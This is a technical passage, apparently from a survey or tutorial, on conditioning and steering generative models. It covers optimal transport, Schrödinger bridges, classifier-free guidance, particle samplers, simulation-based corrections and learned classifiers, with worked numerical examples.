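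Splitting the data by condition also leaves fewer examples for each one, so a few corrupted examples can distort a map badly. *Conditional Unbalanced Optimal Transport Maps* (Yoon, Choi and Choi, 2026) therefore penalizes mismatches within each condition instead of forbidding them, while still keeping the condition itself exact. On CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes, its model needs one pass through the network per picture and outperformed flow-based methods that need 100.

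These methods train a new generator on pairs of conditions and samples, and the generator reproduces the joint law of those pairs. If the samples come from the base model and a classifier labels them, the target is the base model's law conditioned on the label. If the samples come from a new data set, the target does not depend on the base model.

### Events in separate pieces

A continuous map cannot split a connected region, which is a problem when E consists of separate pieces. Suppose a standard normal variable must be either below −1 or above 1. The optimal map from the base law then jumps from −1 to 1 at x = 0. A neural network usually computes a continuous function, so it will send some samples into the gap.

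The steepness of the map determines how many samples land in the gap. If a map treats both sides alike and stretches distances by at most a factor of 10, it sends every x between −0.1 and 0.1 into the gap, and almost 8 per cent of the base samples lie in that range. Reducing this to 1 per cent would require a stretching factor of about 80. The same limit applies to the noiseless flow of a model with a smooth velocity, because that flow is also a continuous map.

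Convex events are much easier to handle because their optimal maps never increase the distance between two points. Luis Caffarelli proved this for the optimal map from a standard normal law to any law whose log-density curves downwards at least as strongly, and restricting the standard normal law to a convex set gives such a law. Mirafzali and Marinescu review the theorem. For example, the map T for the event "above 1" has slope 0.43 at 0 and below 1 everywhere.

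Noise removes the need for a steep map. A Brownian motion that starts at 0, conditioned to end outside the interval from −1 to 1, initially has no drift because it is equally likely to end on either side. The noise soon moves it to one side, and the drift then pushes it further in that direction. The drift becomes steep around 0 late in the run, but few conditioned trajectories are still there by then.

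### The most likely way to reach a given distribution

In 1931 and 1932 Erwin Schrödinger considered a large cloud of independent Brownian particles. An observer records their distribution at the start and again at the end, and the second distribution differs from the one diffusion would normally produce. Schrödinger asked how the particles had most likely got there.

For a large cloud, the answer is the path law closest in KL divergence to the unconstrained one. Given a reference path law R and two distributions μ and ν, the Schrödinger bridge is the path law Q that minimizes

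KL(Q‖R), subject to X₀ having law μ and X₁ having law ν.

Sophia Tang's *Foundations of Schrödinger Bridges for Generative Modeling* (2026) treats diffusion models, flow matching and stochastic control as variations on the Schrödinger bridge problem. The KL divergence between path laws measures control effort, so the bridge is also the process that joins the two distributions with the least effort. Jiang and Nabergoj's *Control, Transport and Sampling* (2024) uses this criterion because many processes satisfy an objective that constrains only the two end distributions. Adding the criterion makes the optimum unique, so the result does not depend on how training was initialized.

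The problem simplifies because the KL divergence splits into two terms. The first compares the joint laws of the endpoints under Q and R. The second compares the laws of the path given its endpoints, and we can make it zero by giving Q the same conditional law as R. If R is a Brownian motion, the path from x to y is then a Brownian bridge. We only have to choose the coupling π of the endpoints.

For Brownian motion whose variance grows by ε over the run, the probability density of moving from x to y is proportional to exp(−|y − x|²/(2ε)). Substituting this into the KL divergence and multiplying by ε leaves a constant plus

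E_π[ ½|X₁ − X₀|² ] + ε·KL(π‖μ⊗ν),

where μ⊗ν is the coupling in which start and finish are independent. Minimizing this expression is called entropic optimal transport. The first term is the usual cost of moving the samples, and the second discourages couplings in which the start determines the finish. The solution multiplies the reference density by one function of the start and one of the finish.

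### When a conditioned process is a bridge

Conditioning on an event E that depends only on where a path ends reweights the path by 1/P(E) if it ends in E and by 0 otherwise. A Schrödinger bridge reweights each path by a function of its start times a function of its end, and conditioning has this form with the function of the start equal to 1. Every process conditioned this way is therefore the Schrödinger bridge between its own starting and final distributions.

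Conversely, when the process starts from a single point, the bridge to any final law ν is an h-transform with final weight ν(x)/p(x). In the running example, its cost is the KL divergence of ν from the standard normal law, so the bridge to the uniform law between 1 and 2 attains the previous section's lower bound of 2.09 nats.

The two problems have different solutions when the start is random and we may not change its distribution. In the earlier example with a random start, conditioning on a finish above 1 shifts the mean of the start from 0 to 0.76. A bridge from the original start to the conditioned final distribution keeps the starting mean at 0, but it must also weight paths by their starting points, which changes the relative probabilities of successful paths. The bridge also needs more than 2.96 nats of control, the minimum for bringing all runs into E from that start, because the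 control that achieves this minimum gives the wrong final distribution. In a memoryless process, conditioning leaves the start unchanged, so the two solutions agree.

Constructing a Schrödinger bridge also requires samples from the final law or a formula for its density, whereas an h-transform requires only a test of whether a finished sample lies in E. An engineer who has this test but no conditioned samples cannot yet set up a Schrödinger problem.

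### What remains when the noise vanishes

Suppose the starting distribution is standard normal and the Brownian motion adds only a small variance ε. Moving a sample by a distance d then adds about d²/(2ε) nats of relative entropy, which grows without bound as ε goes to 0. The result in this limit depends on what we prescribe.

| What we prescribe | What happens in the limit | Mean squared displacement |
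|---|---|---|
| The starting law, and that every run ends in E | Projection, max(x, 1) | 1.92 |
| Only that every run ends in E | Runs start above 1 and stay where they are | 0 |
| The starting law and the final law P(·\|E) | Optimal map T | 2.68 |

The middle row shows the conditioned process. Changing its starting distribution adds at most 1.84 nats in the limit, however small ε is, so the process stops moving samples and only selects their starting points, as in a conditioned noiseless flow. The Schrödinger bridge can't change its starting distribution because both ends are prescribed, and it converges to the straight paths of optimal transport.

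An example with normal laws shows how quickly this happens. The optimal map from N(0, 1) to N(3, 1) adds 3 to every sample, so its mean squared displacement is 9. With ε = 1, the bridge's start and end points have correlation 0.62 and a mean squared displacement of 9.76. With ε = 0.1, the correlation is 0.95 and the displacement is 9.10. Mirafzali and Marinescu describe a recent theorem that gives the leading error for smooth laws with strongly concave log-densities. For a sample that starts at x, the bridge's average endpoint differs from the endpoint under Brenier's map by about ε/2 times the score of the starting law at x. In the example with ε = 0.1, this difference is −0.05x, which agrees with the correlation of 0.95.

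### Computing a bridge by alternating fitting

We rarely know the two functions in the solution, but we can find them by correcting the start and end distributions one at a time. Suppose particles sit in one of two places, A or B, and half start in each. Under the reference process, a particle stays where it is over the run with probability 0.9, so 50 per cent should end in A, but an observer finds 80 per cent there.

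We write the four combinations of start and finish in a table. First, we rescale all the entries that end in A, and all those that end in B, so that the final shares are 80 and 20 per cent. This spoils the starting shares, so we rescale by starting place to restore them. This in turn spoils the final shares, though by less than before. At the end of the first four rounds, the final share in A is 64.0, 74.4, 78.5 and 79.6 per cent. The limit is the Schrödinger bridge:

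| | Ends in A | Ends in B |
|---|---|---|
| Starts in A | 49.6% | 0.4% |
| Starts in B | 30.4% | 19.6% |

Optimal transport would move 30 per cent of the particles from B to A and none from A to B. The bridge still moves a few particles from A to B because the reference process does. Rescaling rows and columns also preserves the table's odds ratio, which is 81.

The procedure is called Sinkhorn's algorithm or iterative proportional fitting. A table is infeasible for image models, so each correction is made by training a network. The network learns to run the latest process in reverse from the correct distribution at one end, using a regression similar to score matching. The next network does the same from the other end. Errors accumulate from round to round. A newer family of methods repeatedly simulates the endpoints, joins them with fresh Brownian bridges, and fits a new process to the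 average drift of those bridges at each time and position. According to Mirafzali and Marinescu, the exact version converges at a geometric rate for some well-behaved distributions, but the versions that use neural networks still lack comparable guarantees.

Ma, Tan and Xu (2025), in *Schrödinger bridge for generative AI*, note that alternating schemes can be unstable when the two constraints differ greatly. They replace the required final law with a penalty for missing it and prove that the solution approaches the bridge at a linear rate as the penalty grows. The penalized problem has a solution even when no bridge exists, for instance when the final law has infinite KL divergence from anything the reference process can produce. A finite penalty can also keep the model from overfitting a small data set.

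### Transporting activations inside a network

Transport maps can also steer a model by changing its activations, the intermediate numbers that a neural network computes on the way to its output. In *Controlling Language and Diffusion Models by Transporting Activations*, Rodríguez, Blaas and colleagues (2024) run two sets of sentences through the model, one with an unwanted property such as toxicity and one without it. They average each activation over the tokens of each sentence, which gives two lists of numbers per activation, one for each set.

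They then sort both lists, pair the smallest with the smallest and so on, as the optimal map on the line would, and fit a straight line

T(a) = ωa + β

to the pairs by least squares. The program applies these maps whenever the model generates text. Because a change in one layer affects all later ones, they fit the maps layer by layer, each time with the earlier maps already in place. A strength λ between 0 and 1 moves the activation part of the way, to (1 − λ)a + λT(a). Many earlier steering methods add a fixed vector to the activations, which corresponds to ω = 1. Such a shift matches the averages of the two lists but ignores any difference in their spread.

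On prompts chosen to provoke toxic text, the maps reduced the share of toxic continuations by the language model Gemma2-2B from 4.17 to 0.56 per cent. The model's score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, fell from 53.1 to 51.3 per cent. Simply shifting the averages worked equally well, with 0.54 per cent toxic and an MMLU score of 51.6 per cent, so matching the spread brought no benefit in this experiment. Matching the spread helped slightly on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model avoids common misconceptions: accuracy rose from 21.1 to 26.0 per cent with the full maps and to 25.1 per cent with the shift. In the image generator SDXL, the maps raised the share of pictures in a requested style from about 12 to about 95 per cent, while the pictures kept about 80 per cent of their similarity to the original prompt.

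The best strength was close to 1 in most of these tests, as the theory predicts for a complete transport. For making the model write about a given concept, the full maps worked best at about 1 and the shift at about 2.5. Knowing roughly what strength to use is the clearest practical gain from the transport view, since users of other methods often have to search for a suitable strength for each model and task.

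Activation transport still does not sample from P(·|E). It matches distributions of activations, not of outputs, and its target comes from a collection of example sentences rather than the model's own acceptable outputs. It also treats each activation separately. If two activations have correlation −0.8 in toxic sentences and 0.8 in non-toxic ones, but each has the same distribution in both sets, both maps are the identity and the correlation does not change. Rodríguez and colleagues list treating activations independently and using linear maps as limitations, and they leave activation distributions with several peaks to future work.

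Their measurements on ordinary text also show the difference. Conditioning on non-toxic output cannot make any non-toxic text less likely. Perplexity is higher when a model gives a text lower probability, so exact conditioning should leave it unchanged or slightly lower on Wikipedia sentences, nearly all of which are presumably non-toxic. Under the activation maps it rose from 13.98 to 14.79, so the typical probability of a token fell by about 5 per cent. The maps move the activations of harmless text too, just as T moves a sample that is already above 1.

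Later methods also transport activations but refine how they do it. *Steering by Influence* (2026) describes LinEAS, which also uses a separate straight-line map for each activation. *Concept Heterogeneity-aware Representation Steering* (2026) considers distributions of whole activation vectors, for example under refusal and under compliance, and presents optimal transport as the least disruptive way to align them. *Conditional Optimal Bridge for Riemannian Activation Steering* (2026) replaces the map with a Schrödinger bridge from undesired to desired activations. The bridge moves an activation according to its current position, and leaves it unchanged where the examples provide too little support. Working with whole vectors can capture correlations that separate maps miss. But the target is still a distribution of activations, and matching it does not determine the relative probabilities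 of the texts the model then writes.

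## Approximating the correction during sampling

Sampling from P(·|E) requires the gradient of log h at every step, but h(t,x) is an average over all the finished samples that the partly denoised sample x could become. In a large model, generating even one of them takes many network calls. Engineers can train another network, such as a classifier for noisy images, to supply the correction. The methods in this section avoid that extra training by replacing the average with a single guess, using a model that already takes the condition as an input, or estimating the average by simulation.

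### Guessing the finished sample

A network that estimates the score also provides an estimate of the clean sample. This estimate, x̂(t,x), is the average of the clean samples that could have led to x. Reconstruction guidance evaluates the constraint at this one point. With w again the weight of a finished sample (1 or 0 for a hard constraint, exp(r/λ) for a reward), the approximation is

h(t,x) = E[ w(X₁) | Xₜ = x ] ≈ w(x̂(t,x)),

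and the added term in the score is the gradient of log w(x̂(t,x)) with respect to x. To compute it, a program differentiates log w at the predicted clean sample and carries the result back through the denoising network.

The main advantage is that w only has to handle clean samples. Universal guidance can therefore use any differentiable loss from a network trained on ordinary images. Diffusion posterior sampling uses the same approximation to reconstruct an image from a measurement, such as a blurred photograph. However, the predicted clean image is blurry early in sampling, unlike the images the loss network was trained on. *Conditional Diffusion Models and Steering* warns that the resulting gradients can be unreliable. Their size also varies sharply with t, so users have to tune the guidance strength over time.

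The method fails when the constraint is a hard threshold. In the running example, the average endpoint of a Brownian motion at x is x itself, so the approximation sets h to 1 above the threshold of 1 and to 0 below it. At x = 0.5 and t = 0.25, the true h is 0.282 and the true correction is 1.38, but the approximate log h is minus infinity and has no usable gradient. Above the threshold, the gradient is zero. If a program also treats the undefined gradient as zero, the process is unchanged and 84 per cent of the samples still violate the constraint.

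Smoothing the threshold restores a gradient, but the resulting correction is wrong. Suppose we replace the jump with Φ((x − 1)/0.1), which rises from almost 0 to almost 1 between 0.8 and 1.2. At the start of the run, the exact correction for this smoothed constraint is 1.51, but reconstruction guidance gives 101. It pushes the trajectory to the threshold almost at once, then pushes it back whenever it drops below. As the smoothing width shrinks to zero, the process becomes a Brownian motion that starts at 1 and is reflected upward whenever it returns to 1. All its samples satisfy the constraint, but their mean is 1.80 instead of 1.525, and 4.6 per cent exceed 3 instead of 0.9 per cent.

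The method can also distort the result when the constraint is already smooth. Suppose an instrument measures the finished sample with a noise variance of 0.01 and reads 1. The exact correction at the start is 0.99, but the point estimate gives 100. The samples end up with nearly the right mean but half the right variance, so a user would overestimate how precisely the measurement determines the answer. The error comes from ignoring how much the endpoint can still vary. Mirafzali and Marinescu describe methods that replace the single point with a normal distribution around it. This would be exact in the running example, where the endpoint is normal, but not for a picture that could become either a cat or a dog, because its possible endpoints don't follow a normal distribution.

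Reconstruction guidance is exact in the running example when the reward is linear in the output. In general, it works best when log w is nearly linear over the range of possible endpoints, which tends to happen late in sampling.

### Classifier-free guidance

For text prompts, the standard tool is classifier-free guidance, which Jonathan Ho and Tim Salimans introduced in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance* (2022). During pretraining, the trainer replaces the prompt y with an empty one at random, typically for 10 to 20 per cent of examples. The same network then estimates both the score with the prompt, s(t,x|y), and the score without it, s(t,x). By Bayes' rule their difference is ∇ log h, where h(t,x) is the probability of the prompt given the noisy image. The sampler uses

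s_γ(t,x) = s(t,x) + γ·( s(t,x|y) − s(t,x) ).

The guidance scale γ multiplies the correction, and γ = 1 gives the exact correction. Some papers use γ − 1 as the scale, so their exact value is 0. Each step needs the network's output both with and without the prompt. The method works only for the kinds of conditions used in training.

Users set the scale above 1 because pictures made at γ = 1 tend to be incoherent and to follow the prompt poorly. *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) reports that the FID of DiT-XL/2, an image model trained on labelled photographs, fell from 9.62 without guidance to 2.27 at a scale of 1.5. FID measures the distance between the statistics of generated and real pictures. Larger scales make individual pictures even more recognizable, but FID gets worse again because the pictures become too alike. Very large scales also oversaturate the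 colours.

#### Why a larger scale changes the target

At any fixed time, s_γ is the score of a density proportional to pₜ(x)·pₜ(y|x)^γ. It is tempting to conclude that the finished samples follow the powered law, with density proportional to p(x)·p(y|x)^γ. But the correction that leads to the powered law is

∇ log E[ p(y|X₁)^γ | Xₜ = x ],

and guidance uses γ·∇ log E[ p(y|X₁) | Xₜ = x ]. These differ because the average of a power is not the power of the average.

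The difference is clearest for a hard event, where p(y|x) is 0 or 1. Raising it to the power γ changes nothing, so the powered law is the conditioned law for every γ. The exact correction therefore stays the same, but guidance multiplies it by γ. In the running example, γ = 2 raises the initial drift from 1.525 to 3.05, and with the same noise every trajectory ends at least as high as it would at γ = 1.

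By Girsanov's theorem, guidance multiplies the weight that a successful trajectory has under exact conditioning by exp(−γ(γ − 1)·C), where C = ½∫|∇ log h|² dt is the effort the exact correction requires along that trajectory. At γ = 2, this factor is only 1.8 per cent as large for a trajectory that needs 3 nats of effort as for one that needs 1 nat. Trajectories that end just above the threshold need the most effort, so for every γ above 1 the density at the threshold drops from 1.525 to zero.

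Jiang and Ma (2026), in *Analytic Distribution of Classifier-Free Guidance for Schedule Design*, prove a corresponding formula for the noiseless sampler. Its samples follow the powered law multiplied by

exp( −½γ(γ − 1)·∫ g(t)²·|s(t,Xₜ|y) − s(t,Xₜ)|² dt ),

and rescaled, with the integral taken along the trajectory that leads to the sample. Guidance thus penalizes pictures whose trajectories passed through regions where the prompt made a large difference to the score. Jiang and Ma also point out that a constant scale gives too much weight to the noisiest part of the run. Their schedule, which corrects for this, reduced oversaturation at strong guidance on three versions of Stable Diffusion.

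*Classifier-Free Guidance is a Predictor-Corrector* (Bradley and Nakkiran, 2024) gives an example that we can solve completely. The samples are normal with mean 0, and their variance is 2 without the condition and 1 with it. All the distributions below are also normal with mean 0, and the table gives their variances.

| Scale γ | Powered law | Guidance, noisy sampler | Guidance, noiseless sampler |
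|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.67 | 0.58 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.13 |
| 8 | 0.22 | 0.13 | 0.008 |

The noisy and noiseless samplers agree only at γ = 1, so with guidance the choice of sampler changes the target as well as the numerical error. Bradley and Nakkiran also prove that, in the limit of small steps, each step of the noisy sampler combines a noiseless step towards the ordinary conditional law with a step of Langevin dynamics. Langevin dynamics is a random walk that settles into a chosen law if it runs long enough. Here that law is the powered law at the current noise level, with exponent 2γ − 1. Since sampling moves on to the next noise level at once, the walk does not run long enough to settle.

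#### What guided models produce

Studies of one-dimensional examples with two classes found that strong guidance pushes samples to the edge of a class, away from its typical members. *Angle Domain Guidance* (2025) reports that with more classes and dimensions, this happens only for what it calls surface classes. According to Mirafzali and Marinescu, the distortions disappear for mixtures of normal distributions in very high dimensions if the number of classes grows more slowly than exponentially with the dimension. The distortions remain in every dimension when the conditions form a continuous range, and text prompts may be closer to that case.

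In *Understanding Mode Collapse in Diffusion Models under Classifier-Free Guidance*, Pfrommer, Yuan and colleagues (2026) observe that models generate much worse pictures without a prompt than with one. They therefore describe the output without a prompt by a single normal distribution and the output with a prompt by several clusters at equal distances from its centre. In this model, guidance multiplies each cluster's distance from the centre by γ, which exaggerates the cluster's features. It also favours samples close to a prototype, the sample that the sampler produces from a starting noise of exactly zero. The factor that concentrates samples around this prototype never becomes narrower than one of the original clusters, however large γ is.

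A test of this on FLUX-Klein-9B, an image model, used prompts whose images split almost evenly between two types at γ = 1, such as a subject facing left or right. As γ increased, the type shown by the prototype became more common, but the other did not disappear. The test used an approximation of the prototype because starting the real model from zero noise often gave defective images.

Samples also deviate from the powered law in masked diffusion, which generates text and other discrete data by filling in hidden tokens. *What Exactly Does Guidance Do in Masked Discrete Diffusion Models* (2025) found this deviation at every guidance scale above the exact one. The paper suggests that guidance may help because its distortion offsets errors in the learned scores. The FID results fit this explanation because FID compares generated pictures with real ones, and a moderate scale can bring the output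 closer to the true conditional distribution even as it moves away from the model's own. If the explanation is right, better models should need less guidance, and Pfrommer and colleagues expect the same of better unconditional models.

### Correcting a guess with particles

A particle method, or sequential Monte Carlo, uses an approximate h to choose which unfinished samples to continue and then corrects for the errors in that approximation. In the twisted version, the same approximation also guides the steps. Let ĥ(t,x) be any positive approximation whose final value ĥ(1,x) is the exact weight w(x). We start N unfinished samples, called particles, from the base model's noise and give each the weight ĥ(0,X₀). Then we repeat three operations:

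1. Propagate: move each particle from x to a new position x′, drawn from a proposal q(x′|x). This can be the base model's step or a step with reconstruction guidance.
2. Weight: multiply the particle's weight by p(x′|x)·ĥ(t+Δ,x′) / ( q(x′|x)·ĥ(t,x) ), where p is the base model's step.
3. Resample: if the weights have become too unequal, draw N particles with replacement in proportion to their weights, and reset the weights to be equal.

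Uehara and colleagues measure how unequal the weights are by the effective sample size, (Σwᵢ)²/Σwᵢ². It equals N when all N particles have the same weight and 1 when one particle has all the weight.

Suppose four particles in the running example have reached −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1 at t = 0.25. If we use the exact h and the base model's steps, their weights are proportional to 0.042, 0.124, 0.282 and 0.5, which gives an effective sample size of 2.6. Resampling produces an average of 2.1 copies of the particle at 1 and 0.2 of the one at −0.5. The copies then separate because each gets fresh noise.

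The method can correct a poor ĥ because its intermediate values cancel when we multiply the weights along a trajectory, as they do in the h-transform. The product is w(X₁) times the ratio of the base model's path probability to the proposal's, which is the weight we need for the target law whatever the intermediate values of ĥ were. The twisted diffusion sampler is therefore exact in the sense that its weighted particles converge to the target as N goes to infinity.

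The guarantee is of little use when N is small. With one particle, resampling does nothing and the output follows the proposal. With four particles in the running example, all four miss the threshold half the time if we use the base model's steps and ĥ carries no information until the end. A badly wrong ĥ can be worse than an uninformative one. For example, the point estimate for the hard threshold sets ĥ to zero at 0.5, so it would discard a particle there that has a 28 per cent chance of success. ĥ must therefore stay positive wherever success is possible.

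Resampling also reduces variety. Even when four particles have equal weights, each has a 32 per cent chance of being left out when four are drawn with replacement. After several rounds, all the particles may descend from one early ancestor and share its coarse structure. The effective sample size does not measure this loss, since four identical particles with equal weights still have an effective size of 4. Uehara and colleagues warn that the problem gets worse as λ decreases, because the particle with the highest estimated reward then takes nearly all the weight. SVDD, an alternative they describe, draws several possible next steps for each particle and selects one by weight. Particles no longer replace one another, but this also means that a particle that has gone wrong stays in the batch.

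### Feynman–Kac steering

Feynman–Kac steering extends these particle methods to rewards without a gradient and to discrete data, including text. It targets the tilted law and builds the intermediate weights from rewards of unfinished samples. Mirafzali and Marinescu report that a text-to-image model with 0.8 billion parameters, steered this way, followed prompts more faithfully than a fine-tuned model with 2.6 billion. Extra computation during sampling can therefore substitute for a larger model and for fine-tuning, at least on this measure. But a method that collapses onto a few high-scoring images can also score well on prompt fidelity, so a higher score does not show that the samples follow the tilted law.

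Feynman–Kac steering can score only slightly higher than generating several pictures and keeping the best. Zhu and colleagues compared several methods on Stable Diffusion 1.5 with ImageReward as the reward. Keeping the best of four pictures gave an average score of 0.70, and Feynman–Kac steering with four particles gave 0.74. With eight pictures or particles, the scores were 0.90 and 0.93. These differences are no larger than the reported uncertainties.

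The same weighting can correct classifier-free guidance. Feynman–Kac correctors, which Mirafzali and Marinescu also describe, run the guided process with many particles and weight them to account for the difference between that process and the powered law. The weighted particles then approximate the powered law at every time, though the approximation is again exact only in the limit of infinitely many particles.

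### Estimating the correction by simulation

Zhu and colleagues' method, DOIT, estimates ∇ log h itself and needs no gradient of the reward. From the current position x, it simulates M complete runs of the base model. The average final weight of these runs estimates h. For the gradient, DOIT uses the identity

∇h(t,x) = E[ w(X₁)·∇ₓ log φ(Xₜ₊Δ | x) | Xₜ = x ],

where φ is the normal density of the sampler's next step. The derivative acts on φ, which is smooth, and never on w. Dividing the two estimates gives the correction.

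In the running example, this means simulating M runs from x, keeping those that end above 1, averaging their first steps, and dividing by the length of the time step. The runs that end above 1 tend to start with a slightly larger upward step, and the correction comes from this excess.

The excess is hard to measure because a single step is mostly noise. At x = 0.5 and t = 0.25, with steps of 0.01, estimating the correction of 1.38 from a thousand runs gives a standard error of 0.6. Averaging the displacement over the whole remaining run, as in the formula from Malliavin calculus, reduces the standard error to 0.035. For a general diffusion, however, that formula requires computing the matrices Jᵣ along every run.

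#### The guarantee

When h is small, dividing by an estimate of it can produce very large corrections, so DOIT replaces any estimate below a level η with η. Zhu and colleagues set η = M^(−1/6) and prove that, with high probability, the mean squared error of the correction shrinks as M^(−1/6), up to logarithmic factors. The rate does not depend on the dimension. They assume that P(E) is at least some ρ > 0 and that the score network does not change too abruptly with its input.

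They then bound the total variation distance between the output and the data distribution conditioned on E. The bound is a constant times

TV(D, P)/ρ + √( κ·log-terms/M^(1/6) + discretization error ),

where D is the law of the data and κ collects the effect of the noise in the individual steps. The first term is the base model's error, magnified by conditioning. The simulation term shrinks only as M^(−1/12), so halving it takes about 4,096 times as many runs per step.

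The cutoff η also has a larger effect than the rate implies. With M = 1,000 it is 0.32, twice the initial value of h in the running example, so it would cut the correction at the start from 1.525 to 0.77. Lowering the cutoff to P(E) takes about 63,000 runs per step in this example, and 10¹⁸ for an event with probability one in a thousand. The theorem establishes that the method converges, but for rare events rejection sampling takes far less computation than this many runs.

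#### The practical version

In most experiments, Zhu and colleagues use a practical version that avoids full simulation. It draws M possible next steps, predicts the clean sample from each, and evaluates the reward at each prediction. This needs no extra network calls because it reuses a score that the sampler has already computed. They state in their conference abstract that the guarantee applies to the full simulation, while the benchmark results come from the practical version.

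On Stable Diffusion 1.5, they used an automatic aesthetic score as the reward.

| Method | Mean aesthetic score | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 6.37 | 1.3 |
| DOIT, practical | 6.73 | 1.7 |
| DOIT, full simulation | 6.71 | 39.6 |

The shortcut did not lower the average reward here. But both versions multiplied the correction by 6, so neither targeted the exact tilted distribution, and equal average rewards do not imply equal distributions. The reward was also a graded score. With a hard threshold and small steps, the M predicted samples would differ only slightly and usually all pass or all fail, which would give the correction no direction.

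DOIT also improves methods that choose among several candidates. Adding it raised ImageReward from 0.70 to 0.88 for best-of-four sampling and from 1.09 to 1.12 for a tree search with eight particles.

The main benchmark was D4RL, a set of simulated robot tasks. The base models propose actions learned from recorded behaviour, and the reward is a learned estimate of future return. DOIT averaged 87.6 on nine locomotion tasks, compared with 86.1 for the best other training-free method and 86.6 for the best method that uses training. It matched or beat the other training-free methods on eight of the nine tasks, though its lead was often smaller than the reported uncertainty.

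### Why no method can always work

A better approximation cannot remove the difficulty in every case. *Diffusion Posterior Sampling is Computationally Intractable* (Gupta, Jalal and colleagues, 2024) proves that some base models are easy to sample from but hard to condition, assuming that one-way functions exist. A one-way function is quick to compute, but given a typical output, no fast algorithm can find an input that produces it. Most of modern cryptography depends on this assumption.

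The basic construction uses a distribution whose samples are a random bit string s followed by f(s). Sampling is easy because we draw s and compute f(s). If we condition on an observed value of f(s), the first half of the sample must be an input that f maps to that value, so a fast conditional sampler would give a fast way to invert f.

The proof also has to show that a diffusion model can represent the distribution. With moderate noise, many strings could have led to the same noisy sample, and a network might be unable to compute the score. Gupta and colleagues therefore encode each bit of f(s) in a coordinate drawn from a normal distribution restricted to a fine grid. The bit determines whether the grid consists of multiples of a small number or the points halfway between them. Heavy noise blurs both grids into the same normal distribution, which has a simple score. With light noise, the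 strings are still far apart, so the network can find the nearest one and use its score. A network of moderate size can therefore approximate the score at every noise level, and unconditional sampling is provably fast.

The theorem concerns linear measurements of the finished sample with a little Gaussian noise. It rules out any polynomial-time algorithm that is even roughly correct for most measurements on all such distributions. This includes particle methods, so a polynomial number of particles is not always enough. Training a network can't always avoid the problem either, because a network that could be trained quickly and computed ∇ log h accurately would give a fast sampler. In this construction, it is hard to find even one valid sample, let alone to draw samples in the right proportions.

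Under the stronger assumption that inverting some one-way function takes exponential time, conditioning takes time exponential in the number of measurements m. Rejection sampling takes nearly the same time, so no general method can be much faster. Kim and colleagues give a similar result for language models, using a constraint that encodes a logic puzzle, but they assume P ≠ NP instead.

The theorem still allows efficient sampling in some cases. Rejection sampling is practical when the number of measurements is small, or when the event is as common as the one in the running example. For rarer events, a method can still be fast on distributions with more structure than a cryptographic function, which may well include those of photographs and proteins. Proving that a method works on them would require assumptions about the data, because an accurate score is not enough.

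## Learning the correction from samples and labels

An engineer who needs many samples under the same constraint can train a small network in advance to supply the correction. The training data are finished samples, each labelled 1 if it lies in E and 0 otherwise. A program can often assign these labels even when the constraint is not differentiable, as with a chemical filter that accepts or rejects whole molecules.

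### Why pass/fail labels are enough

Let Y be the label of a finished sample, and let the network return a number f when it receives the noisy sample x and the time t. Of all the samples that pass through x at time t, a fraction h(t,x) end in E. The average squared error at that point is therefore

E[ (f − Y)² | Xₜ = x ] = h·(1 − f)² + (1 − h)·f² = (f − h)² + h·(1 − h).

The last term does not depend on f, so the best prediction is f = h. Training f does not require knowing h at any noisy sample, because the labels there average to h.

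Making training pairs takes almost no computation, because we only add noise to a labelled clean sample, as in training a diffusion model, and keep the label. In the running example, we draw X₁ from the standard normal law, label it 1 if it exceeds 1 and 0 otherwise, and set Xₜ = t·X₁ + √(t(1 − t))·ε. Near x = 0.5 at t = 0.25, about 28 per cent of the labels are 1, which agrees with the exact h. Each labelled sample provides pairs at every noise level, and we don't have to run the base model.

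Classifier guidance, which Prafulla Dhariwal and Alexander Nichol introduced in 2021, estimates the same function. It trains a classifier on noisy images and adds the gradient of the classifier's log-probability to the score. Classifiers usually minimize the cross-entropy, whose average at x is −h·log f − (1 − h)·log(1 − f). Setting the derivative with respect to f to zero gives f = h again. Jaiswal and Farooque compared the two losses on four image constraints, using networks of nearly equal size, and found similar pass rates and image quality.

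### Two versions of h

Noising labelled data teaches the network h under the data: the probability that a noisy sample came from a clean one in E. We can instead run the base model, record its trajectories and label where each one ends. This teaches the network h under the model: the probability that the sampler will finish in E. The two agree if the model's score is exact. Otherwise, as Jaiswal and Farooque prove, the difference at x is the average, over the model's runs from x, of

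∫ g²·(true score − model score)·∇h dt,

where h is the version under the data and the integral covers the rest of the run.

Only the version under the model gives an exact h-transform of the process we run, and so produces P(·|E). The version under the data would produce D(·|E), the conditioned law of the data, if we could combine it with the true score, but with an imperfect score it produces neither P(·|E) nor D(·|E).

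For example, suppose the data are standard normal, but the model's Brownian motion has a mistaken drift of 0.5, so its samples have mean 0.5. We condition on a reading of 1 from an instrument with noise variance 1. The conditional mean is then 0.5 for the data and 0.75 for the model. Guiding the model with h computed under the data gives a mean of 0.85, which is further from the data's conditional mean than the model's own, because this correction does not account for the mistaken drift.

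The version under the data still has a guarantee. With the right starting noise, the guided process differs from the ideal one only by the model's score error. Conditioning can raise the average squared error by a factor of at most 1/D(E), so by Girsanov's theorem it raises the bound on the KL divergence by at most the same factor.

Jaiswal and Farooque measured the difference on CIFAR-10, requiring more than 5 per cent of the pixels to be clearly red. They trained a network on noised data and compared its predicted probabilities with the actual pass rates. With 1,000 sampling steps, the average discrepancy was 0.051 both on noised data and along the model's own runs. With 100 steps, the share of unguided images that passed rose from 31.5 to 46.0 per cent, and the discrepancy along the model's runs rose to 0.155. Changing the number of steps changes the model's law and therefore h under the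 model. Guidance with the same network still brought 99.5 per cent of the images into E, so this kind of error can occur even when the pass rate is high.

The version under the model also takes more computation to learn. For handwritten 3s, 5,000 runs of the base model took 5 million network calls and gave only 5,000 independent outcomes.

### A good h with a bad gradient

The sampler uses ∇ log h = ∇h/h, and an estimate of h can have a small error but a large error in its slope. If a network returns h + 0.001·sin(1000x) in the running example, its error never exceeds 0.001, but at the start the slope is 1.242 instead of 0.242, so the correction is 7.8 instead of 1.525. Dividing by h also magnifies slope errors most where success is unlikely, which is where samples need the most steering.

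Experiments on handwritten 3s show a similar gap. Jaiswal and Farooque estimated reference values for h and its correction at 50 noisy images by completing each one 1,000 times. At step 900 of the 1,000 noising steps, where h averaged 0.11, the learned h had a typical error of 0.03. The learned correction had an average cosine of only 0.50 with the reference. Unrelated directions would have a cosine near zero, so the network had learned something useful. Part of the disagreement comes from noise in the reference.

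### Learning the gradient from small movements

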